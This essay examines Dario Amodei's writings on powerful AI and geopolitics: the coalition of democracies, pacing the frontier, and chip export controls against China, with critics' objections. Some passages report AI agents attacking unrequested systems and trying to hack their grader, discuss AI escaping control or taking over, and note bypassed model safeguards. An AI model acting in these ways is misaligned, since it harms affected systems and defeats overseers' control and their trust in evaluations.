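# Dario Amodei on democracies, autocracies and who holds power after powerful AI

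## Why Amodei expects powerful AI to decide which countries hold power

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He began as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014, and worked at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. Dave Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row.

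Since 2024 Amodei has argued that AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power, and that democracies therefore have to lead in it. He makes the case mainly in six texts:

- *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good AI could do in medicine and poor countries. It defines powerful AI and first proposes that a coalition of democracies take the lead.
- *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) answers the alarm over a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and defends limits on chip sales to China.
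- *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers the risks, among them the use of AI to seize power.
- *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) is a policy programme, written mainly for the United States, that ends with a section on leadership by democracies.
- *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) sets out three steps for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.
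- *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's first voluntary moves towards them.

These essays are good evidence of what Amodei believes, and comparing them shows whether his beliefs are consistent, but they cannot show that his forecast is right. Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that everything he was predicting "could very easily be wrong", and in January 2026 that AI might advance more slowly than he imagines.

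### What he means by powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the usual term, artificial general intelligence, which he finds imprecise and weighed down with science fiction. Amodei wrote his own definition in 2024, and he repeated it in January 2026. He has in mind a system that probably resembles today's language models and has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
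- It can use everything a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials or direct experiments, and it does all this better than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
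- The computing power that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The outside world may still hold them up.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as human colleagues do.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He based the speed range on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty.

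Amodei has increased the population of this country over time. In 2024 it was "millions", a figure he tied to the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027. In early 2025 he told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, to picture 10 million people. The January 2026 essay has 50 million and the June 2026 essay 100 million. The later numbers are part of a thought experiment, and he gives no calculation for them. But the number of copies a real country can run depends on how many advanced chips it has, which is a large part of why he cares so much about chip exports.

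### When he expects it

Amodei bases his forecast on scaling laws, the observation that AI models get predictably better at measurable cognitive skills as developers add computing power and training tasks. He and his co-founders were among the first to document this pattern, and by his count more than a decade of evidence now supports it. He extrapolates from the trend to estimate when powerful AI will arrive.

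In October 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. A few months later, on ChinaTalk, he said the critical period for the balance of power would be 2026, 2027 or, at the latest, 2030, so he gave little weight to the prospect of Chinese chipmakers catching up in 10 to 15 years. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, and that there was a "very strong chance" it would come within the next few. He said much the same that year in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. By June he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two.

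Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI moved from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, staying a year or two away each time. But 2026 was only ever his earliest date, his wording grew firmer ("could" in 2024, "likely" in June 2026), and his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. In September 2026, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. By then he was worried about whether safety work could keep up.

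### From intelligence to power

Even if the dates are right, a country would still need a way to turn AI into national power. When Schneider asked how that would happen, Amodei answered loosely that ten million polymaths would "presumably" speed up a country's economy and science, and would also help it analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones.

In June 2026, Amodei developed the idea more fully by imagining a virtual country of 100 million geniuses. It could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, collecting and analysing intelligence, and general science, and still have half its population free for other work. The example leaves out speed. Under the 2024 definition, the geniuses would work at 10 to 100 times human pace, so the 10 million weapons researchers would do as much thinking in a year as 100 million to a billion people.

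He concludes from this that AI will probably become the "dominant source" of a country's military and economic strength. He compares its effect on geopolitics to that of nuclear weapons, and thinks it could be larger. If a country with powerful AI faced one without it, or one only three years behind, he thinks it could be like an army of World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He also expects AI to allow deeper and perhaps permanent repression, so it matters a great deal to him whether the country with the most powerful AI is a democracy.

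Amodei argued in January 2026 that geniuses in a datacenter could act in the physical world despite having no bodies. They could take over machines that already exist, such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build a fleet of robots. He also doubts that they would need a physical presence at all, since people constantly act on behalf of others they have never met. He was asking whether the AI systems themselves could overpower humanity, but his answer also applies to a state that controls them. How fast they could act is a harder question, and his own earlier writing is the best source on the difficulties.

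### The limits he described in 2024

*Machines of Loving Grace* rejects two extreme views: that superhuman AI will transform the world within days, and that data and social habits hold progress back so firmly that extra intelligence adds very little. To find a middle ground, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. He suggests people should likewise ask how much being smarter helps with a given task (the "marginal returns to intelligence") and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

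Amodei lists five things that can limit what powerful AI achieves. The outside world limits how fast work can go, because cells grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to build, and experiments often have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even enormous computing power would extend predictions only slightly further ahead. Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Finally, physical laws set limits that cannot be broken.

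Most of these limits weaken over time, because intelligence gradually "routes around" them, for example by designing a better experiment or a bigger particle accelerator. But at first, Amodei writes, they slow it heavily. He applied the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thought this would probably happen but would affect the world less than people imagine, because other factors would still limit the speed of change.

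*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because it considers human failings and institutional and legal constraints more binding than Amodei does. It is unclear how far this applies to weapons, since a new drone doesn't need a clinical trial but a defence ministry still has to buy it.

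The 2024 essay also allows a rough check on the comparison between the Marines and the swordsmen. The two armies are more than four centuries apart, so for a three-year lag to produce that gap, technology would have to advance at well over a hundred times its normal speed. Amodei's main prediction for biology, the field he knows best, was 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, or about ten times normal. At that rate, a three-year lag would equal about thirty years of normal progress, the gap between an army of 1915 and one of 1945. He was also open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would produce something like the gap between the Marines and the swordsmen. But he conceded that the idea might sound absurd, and he was "very skeptical" of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments and hardware involve delays that intelligence can't remove.

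Biology is an imperfect guide here. Cyberattacks don't require growing cells, so they might improve much faster, while ships and factories might improve more slowly. Even so, the comparison is probably overdrawn. His conclusion doesn't depend on it, since the army of 1915 would also lose badly. But the conclusion does require that the leading country have time to turn thirty years' worth of better designs into weapons its soldiers actually have.

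### A lead in what?

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on education and AI, criticizes this step in the argument. He is responding to a passage in the September essay where Amodei warns that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and that China could come to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to deter an attack, but he calls the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated".

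Bauschard asks which abilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. One country can be ahead in benchmark scores while others are ahead in cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing, energy or the everyday use of AI. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October, without changing what either country can do to the other. A real advantage would look more like a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or repair. Drones also require minerals, components, electricity, trained engineers and a way to get the finished machines to the battlefield. Bauschard asks why these requirements get so little attention when the subject is AI.

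Amodei's texts contain a fair answer to the part of Bauschard's list about abilities. Powerful AI is general by definition, so a system that beats the best humans at nearly every task a remote worker can do would bring a lead in cyber operations, intelligence analysis and weapons design all at once. It would not bring factories, power stations and widespread adoption as directly, so Bauschard's objection still holds for those.

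When Amodei discusses a lead in AI, he is thinking of years rather than a month at the top of a leaderboard. His June comparison assumes a three-year gap, and on ChinaTalk he imagined a two-year American lead, of which the country might use six months to make its systems safe. But the June essay doesn't similarly describe the advantage a six-month lead would give, and Bauschard raises the case of a short lead.

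Amodei wrote in 2024 that a country might turn even a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Recursive self-improvement could make this possible, because the country with the best AI could use it to build the next generation sooner. But his caution from the same essay applies here too, since other factors would still limit how quickly better models could produce results.

The best reply about industry comes from Amodei's policy proposals. The coalition of democracies he describes in June 2026 would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members, keep them from adversaries, and ensure that it produced enough AI-powered drones and had enough AI-driven manufacturing. None of this would be necessary if a better model were sufficient. His phrase "dominant source" also leaves room for other sources. On this reading, AI multiplies what a country's factories, energy supply and alliances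 can do.

That version is easier to defend, but it means that existing industry also matters. If AI multiplies industrial strength, a country with more industry gains more from it, and China has a lot. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China is concentrating on putting AI to use. It spreads cheap models that are close to the frontier and free for anyone to download, and it builds on its position in wireless networks and device manufacturing. Rhodium also describes a Chinese "chokehold" over critical raw materials. To use Amodei's example, the United States could end up with better pilots and China with more planes. A long enough lead in AI might overcome China's industrial advantage, but a lead of a few months probably would not.

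Bauschard makes two further points. The weaker one is that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. The passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their systems, before adding that they could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks".

The other is more troubling, because it gets stronger the more of Amodei's argument one accepts. If a lead in AI decides which countries hold power, a government that sees itself falling behind has a reason to act before the gap becomes permanent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to human-level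 AI. Amodei regards a large American lead as a margin of safety, but it could lead Beijing to think it has little time left to act. Whether China would wait depends partly on what it could expect from a world led by Amodei's coalition.

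## The coalition of democracies, from the 2024 entente to the 2026 proposals

Amodei first described this coalition in "Peace and governance", a section of *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for peace or democracy. Conflicts have two sides, and AI can help both. It may even help autocrats more, since it will probably improve the propaganda and surveillance they rely on. He recalls that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalize China, and many people expected the internet to weaken dictators. He concludes that people who want AI to favour democracy will have to fight for it, and that their victory is "perhaps not even likely".

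### The entente of 2024

Amodei calls his plan an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organisation. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

The coalition would then use its lead to secure military superiority (the stick) and to offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot) in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off taking the same bargain. They would stop competing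 with the democracies to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

He hopes this will lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's forecast of a final triumph for liberal democracy seemed plausible.

Amodei also expects the coalition's lead to change autocracies from within. Democracies could counter hostile propaganda and offer information and AI services that autocracies lack the technical ability to block. He imagines everyone carrying a superhumanly good AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian ruler Slobodan Milošević and has written about how to break a dictator's hold on people's minds. Although AI doesn't favour democracy by itself, Amodei thinks it may come to do so everywhere once democracies control the best systems.

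This makes it hard to persuade China's rulers to accept the bargain. The country would receive the benefits, but its rulers would have to agree to the deal, and they don't want their population to have expert advice on removing them. Amodei's language has also hardened. In 2024 he thought that democracies probably didn't need to spread propaganda of their own. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wanted their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese leader could reasonably infer that losing the AI race might mean losing power at home, and would then have one more reason to act early.

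The 2024 essay also suggests ways AI could improve democracies themselves. AI could help courts apply vague legal standards more consistently, though Amodei doesn't want it to replace judges. It could also watch for violations of basic rights, help citizens find common ground, and make sure people receive the public services they are legally entitled to. Amodei calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and is much less confident in them than in his predictions about medicine.

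### Tegmark's race without a winner

Amodei's plan drew a quick attack from Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*. Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, focuses on the words "scaling quickly", which he takes to mean racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. His argument has four steps:

1. If the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety in order to win.
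2. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The exact date doesn't matter, only which comes first.
3. Whoever builds AGI first will therefore probably lose control of it.
4. In an arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Here both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, which makes it a "suicide race".

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Tegmark pointed out that forecasts for AGI had moved decades closer within a few years, and that control had turned out harder than many researchers expected. Companies mostly trained their models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to have bad goals. He expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, tools and other software, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He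 would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret one, because the company would want any rival that might build AGI first to be able to control it.

Tegmark notes that Amodei agrees AI could take over, and that they disagree only about whether it will. The case for racing depends on how likely that is, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without a race, democracies have a 50% chance of finishing first, and whoever finishes first has an 80% chance of keeping control of the AI. Suppose also that racing raises democracies' chance of finishing first to 90% but cuts the chance of keeping control to 40%. The chance that a democracy ends up with AI it can control then falls slightly, from 40% to 36%. The chance that an autocracy ends up with such AI falls from 40% to 4%, and the chance that nobody is in control rises from 20% to 60%. With these numbers, racing makes sense only for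 someone who thinks AI-powered autocracy is worse than losing control to machines. Tegmark believes the chance of keeping control is very low for either side, in which case finishing first would gain either side almost nothing.

Amodei partly replied in November 2026, arguing that the likelihood of the danger depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and test their systems, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

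Tegmark proposes instead to press ahead with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and to hold back AGI until developers can show that it is safe. He wants numerical guarantees for both the development and the release of AGI, like those for jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow.

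In June 2026 Amodei moved some way towards this when he proposed rules like those for aviation safety, with mandatory testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release. But Tegmark's version requires both governments to believe that nobody can yet control AGI. A government that trusts its own engineers would have a reason to keep developing it, and would gain even more if its rival stopped.

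### Authoritarian or aggressive?

Another objection is that Amodei separates friends from adversaries by whether they are authoritarian, which describes how a state treats its own people. A country that fears attack needs to know whether another state is aggressive abroad. Democracies sometimes invade other countries, as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. The magazine Current Affairs criticizes Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and for supplying AI to an American military whose president, it writes, had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. If the test were aggression, the coalition might admit a peaceful autocracy and exclude an aggressive democracy.

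Amodei's essays partly answer this. In 2024 he gave two reasons for wanting democracies to set the terms: to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them, and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. A state's treatment of its own people is the right test for the second purpose. By June 2026 he had also loosened the requirement a little. He wanted the most powerful nations to be democracies, "or at least" for strong protections against AI-driven repression to exist.

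The objection is stronger on the first purpose. Amodei could reply that courts, legislatures and elections can stop a leader who wants to exploit a huge military advantage, whatever the country has done before. That is a reasonable argument for preferring democracies, but it depends on those checks surviving powerful AI. It also doesn't explain why the coalition he proposed in June would have rules against repression by its members but none against their attacking other countries.

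### The coalition of June 2026

Between the two versions, the basic idea stayed the same. Anthropic, in its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, wrote that democratic societies must lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it to establish global military dominance. *Policy on the AI Exponential* turns the idea into something closer to the outline of a treaty. Amodei lists six areas for cooperation:

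- Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries.
- They would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, so that companies face compatible standards and regulators learn from each other. Police and intelligence agencies would also work together against misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build biological weapons.
- They would spread the economic benefits of AI faster within the coalition and help to bring them to developing countries. For example, they could harmonize the approval of medicines.
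- They would defend each other with AI and against adversaries' AI, and make sure that together they produce enough cyberdefences, drones and secure computing power.
- They would reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
- They would coordinate economic support, since an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, then admit countries that are less naturally aligned but willing to meet its standards. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. If it doesn't, Amodei thinks the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay committed to repression.

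The 2026 proposals keep the supply chain, the shared benefits and the military strength from the 2024 plan. They add common safety rules, economic cooperation and an explicit promise of sovereignty, and they drop the call to scale quickly. In 2024 a country got its share of the benefits by supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. To join under the 2026 proposals, it has to meet standards, including limits on what its own government may do with AI, and a state that isn't fully democratic could conceivably meet them.

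The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the result as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Amodei might not object much to the comparison, since he wrote in 2024 that the world seemed headed for a second Cold War.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a coalition that claims authority because its members are democratic weakens that claim when it writes rules in order to exclude others. It also argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, rules that stop at the coalition's border can't contain them. The institute wants the United Nations General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.

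Amodei can answer that the coalition is open to anyone who meets its standards, though newcomers would have had no say in writing them. The point about the border is harder to answer, because an AI system that escapes control in a Chinese laboratory would also threaten coalition members, and nothing in the June programme gives China a reason to prevent such an escape. Amodei took up this problem three months later.

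### The three-step plan of September 2026

The speed-up from recursive self-improvement and an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face persuaded Amodei that the industry had to slow down. In the incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

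His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" AI progress.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

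The agreement among companies needs help from governments. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally challenging, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree to hold back. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the idea, though he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In November Amodei suggested putting limits into law. Two of his five principles for American legislation are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a requirement to pace the frontier.

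Others had suggested coordinating with other countries before Amodei did. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

By November there had been some progress. Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, announced around President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, and for encouraging further cooperation. He also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Both are modest, because a hotline lets governments warn each other after something has gone wrong but doesn't limit what anyone builds, and Amodei describes the Accord as advocating its measures, not requiring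 them.

### Why slow down but not stop?

Pacing, in Amodei's sense, doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

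Even so, in November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. A few weeks later, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are only partly consistent, because a verified freeze would remove the worry about authoritarian states, and perhaps make a pause feasible, but would still delay the benefits. The condition suggests that his opposition rests more on concern about China than on the other two reasons.

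Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time while keeping the United States ahead, in response to the common objection that any slowdown would let China catch up. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the November essay, Amodei argues that there are other ways to slow or restrain China, that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that fear of China has to be weighed against the need for safety.

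If China kept going at full speed, the extra year or two Amodei now hopes for would use up at least half, and possibly all, of the two-year lead he imagined on ChinaTalk. So the plan works only if China slows down as well, either because it lacks chips or because it agrees to. That is why Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line" on export controls.

Chinese officials and researchers see this combination as the main problem with the plan. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but openly wants to widen the American lead. Some American critics read the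 plan the same way. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

Rivals can sign agreements while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons in 1972, while Western governments kept restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But their arsenals were roughly comparable by then. Amodei is asking China to accept limits while it is behind and the United States is working to keep it behind. China might still agree to measures that protect it from its own AI systems, such as reporting incidents or sharing methods for testing models. It has much less reason to accept a limit on the speed of AI development that would preserve the American lead.

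Any speed limit would also need verification. Embedded evaluators are Amodei's main tool for this, but using them would require China to give outsiders employee-like access to its best laboratories, and China would surely ask for the same in return. The Institute for Progress recommends a smaller first step, in which the two governments would use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and prepare verification measures for later use.

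## The case for chip export controls, checked against the figures

China has little reason to accept a limit on how fast it develops AI, and much of Amodei's plan therefore depends on limiting China's supply of advanced chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. In January 2025 Amodei argued for stronger controls in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser. They wrote that the best chips from the Chinese company Huawei were much less capable than those from the American company Nvidia, and that China might not be able to make enough of them for its own needs. A few weeks later, many people concluded from a Chinese model that the controls had already failed.

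### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. V3 was trained mainly on large amounts of text. R1 added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and teaches it to reason through problems in steps. DeepSeek said training V3 cost about $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after R1 came out, as people concluded that a Chinese company had done for a few million dollars what cost American companies billions.

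Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, explains the two models by three trends:

- **Scaling.** To illustrate the scaling laws behind his forecast, he supposes that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.
- **Falling costs.** Better algorithms and hardware make any given level of ability cheaper to reach. In 2020 his team estimated that algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the overall rate was about fourfold. Companies spend the savings on smarter models, so their budgets keep rising.
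- **New training methods.** In 2024 companies began to scale up reinforcement learning. They were spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a while several companies could build good reasoning models.

Amodei thinks V3 was the real achievement because of its impressive engineering, and that R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had already done. But he rejects the comparison between V3's training cost and the billions spent by American companies, which compares one training run with a company's whole budget. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced chips worth around $1 billion. He concludes that DeepSeek came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, "for a good deal less cost".

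The delay accounts for part of the saving. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 4^(7/12), or about 2.2, in 7 months and 4^(10/12), or about 3.2, in 10. Amodei also judges V3 to be worse than the American models, and he counts that gap as another factor of two. Together, the delay and the lower quality would make a model 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper. A $6 million V3 would then be on trend if the American model had cost between $27 million and $38 million, which fits "a few tens of millions". Amodei's own figure is about eightfold because he allows for nearly a full year of falling costs.

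This conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold yearly rate, which is a guess. If the rate were 1.68 times a year, the same delay would explain a factor of only 1.4 or 1.5, and V3 would look like an unusually large gain in efficiency. The true rate is probably well above 1.68, since that estimate was old and left out hardware improvements.

Even if DeepSeek was on trend, that doesn't show the export controls were working. Amodei's evidence that they were is the mix of chips DeepSeek reportedly had. Some were types it could have bought before the United States banned them, some were weaker types that were still legal, and some it had probably got from smugglers. He argues that without controls, all of its chips would have been the best ones.

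### A unipolar or a bipolar world

The argument for controls depends on the much larger numbers of chips that future AI would need. Amodei expected powerful AI to need millions of chips, costing at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. In his view, several American companies would certainly have that many, but China could not make enough good chips itself in time. It would need American ones, and only well-enforced export controls could stop it from getting them.

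If the controls hold, the world will be unipolar, with only the United States and its allies having powerful AI, at least for a time, and perhaps for much longer if recursive self-improvement keeps them ahead. If the controls fail, the world will be bipolar, and China will have powerful AI too. Amodei doubts that this would stay balanced, even if the two sides' AI were equally good, because he thinks China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Combined with its large industrial base, this might give China a commanding lead in everything else.

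Amodei says the aim of export controls is to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But a hospital can use the same chips as easily as an army can. If China can't buy them, it has to get those benefits through foreign products and services, on terms other countries set.

The American government has not always followed his advice. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which ended the presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China and let officials judge each application separately. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

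### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, extends the argument and estimates the American lead in two scenarios. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, the US government doesn't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than its rivals and sells cheap, adequate AI to much of the world.

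The paper cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the restrictions. Both figures are projections, and the second assumes the government adopts the policy Anthropic is asking for.

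*The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, allows a partial check of the elevenfold figure. It reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That is a ratio of about seven to one before any effect from tighter rules, so eleven to one is plausible. But the count is based on where the chips are, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

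The paper doesn't derive the lead of 12 to 24 months from these figures. It says only that such a lead "may be possible".

### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking a model's score and asking how long ago the best closed models first reached it. Most of them compare open-weight models with closed ones, and in 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Their results differ quite a lot:

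- **Three months.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of ability. On December 3 the leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier.
- **Four months.** Epoch AI found this average gap since January 2026 on its own general index.
- **Four to seven months in cybersecurity.** AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives this range for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI, a British government institute, had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
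- **Six to seven months in cybersecurity.** Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, tested the newer GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai.
- **Eight to ten months on private tests.** *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, and found a gap of only 4 to 6 months on those whose questions are public.

The last result suggests that public benchmarks overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers can prepare for them. The real gap may also be larger because, as Raschka points out, companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. On the other hand, Anthropic notes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed, and a comparison of open-weight models leaves those out.

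The gap has also widened and narrowed over time. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that the period when several companies could build good reasoning models would soon end, and that the difference in chips would grow. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, so he seems to have been right at first. By 2026 the gap was narrowing again. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than any open model since R1, "with far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI.

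In cybersecurity, a lead of this size gave defenders a useful head start, but nothing close to military dominance. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own from start to finish. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also strong at building cyberattacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests.

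### Is the lead large enough?

The measured gaps run from 3 to 10 months, still shorter than the lead Amodei's argument needs. Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months. On ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year lead, and he assumed three years when he compared Marines with swordsmen.

Chinese models' lag is also much smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. At that rate, a sevenfold difference equals about two years of growth, so Chinese models would be roughly two years behind if compute alone determined how good a model is.

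Anthropic attributes the discrepancy to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. It could also be that Chinese engineers get more out of each chip, or that extra chips help less than Amodei thinks. These explanations are hard to tell apart while the loopholes stay open. Amodei said in 2025 that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important, and Anthropic said in 2026 that a small gap was a reason to tighten them. They would presumably have taken a large gap as proof that the controls worked, so their argument needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

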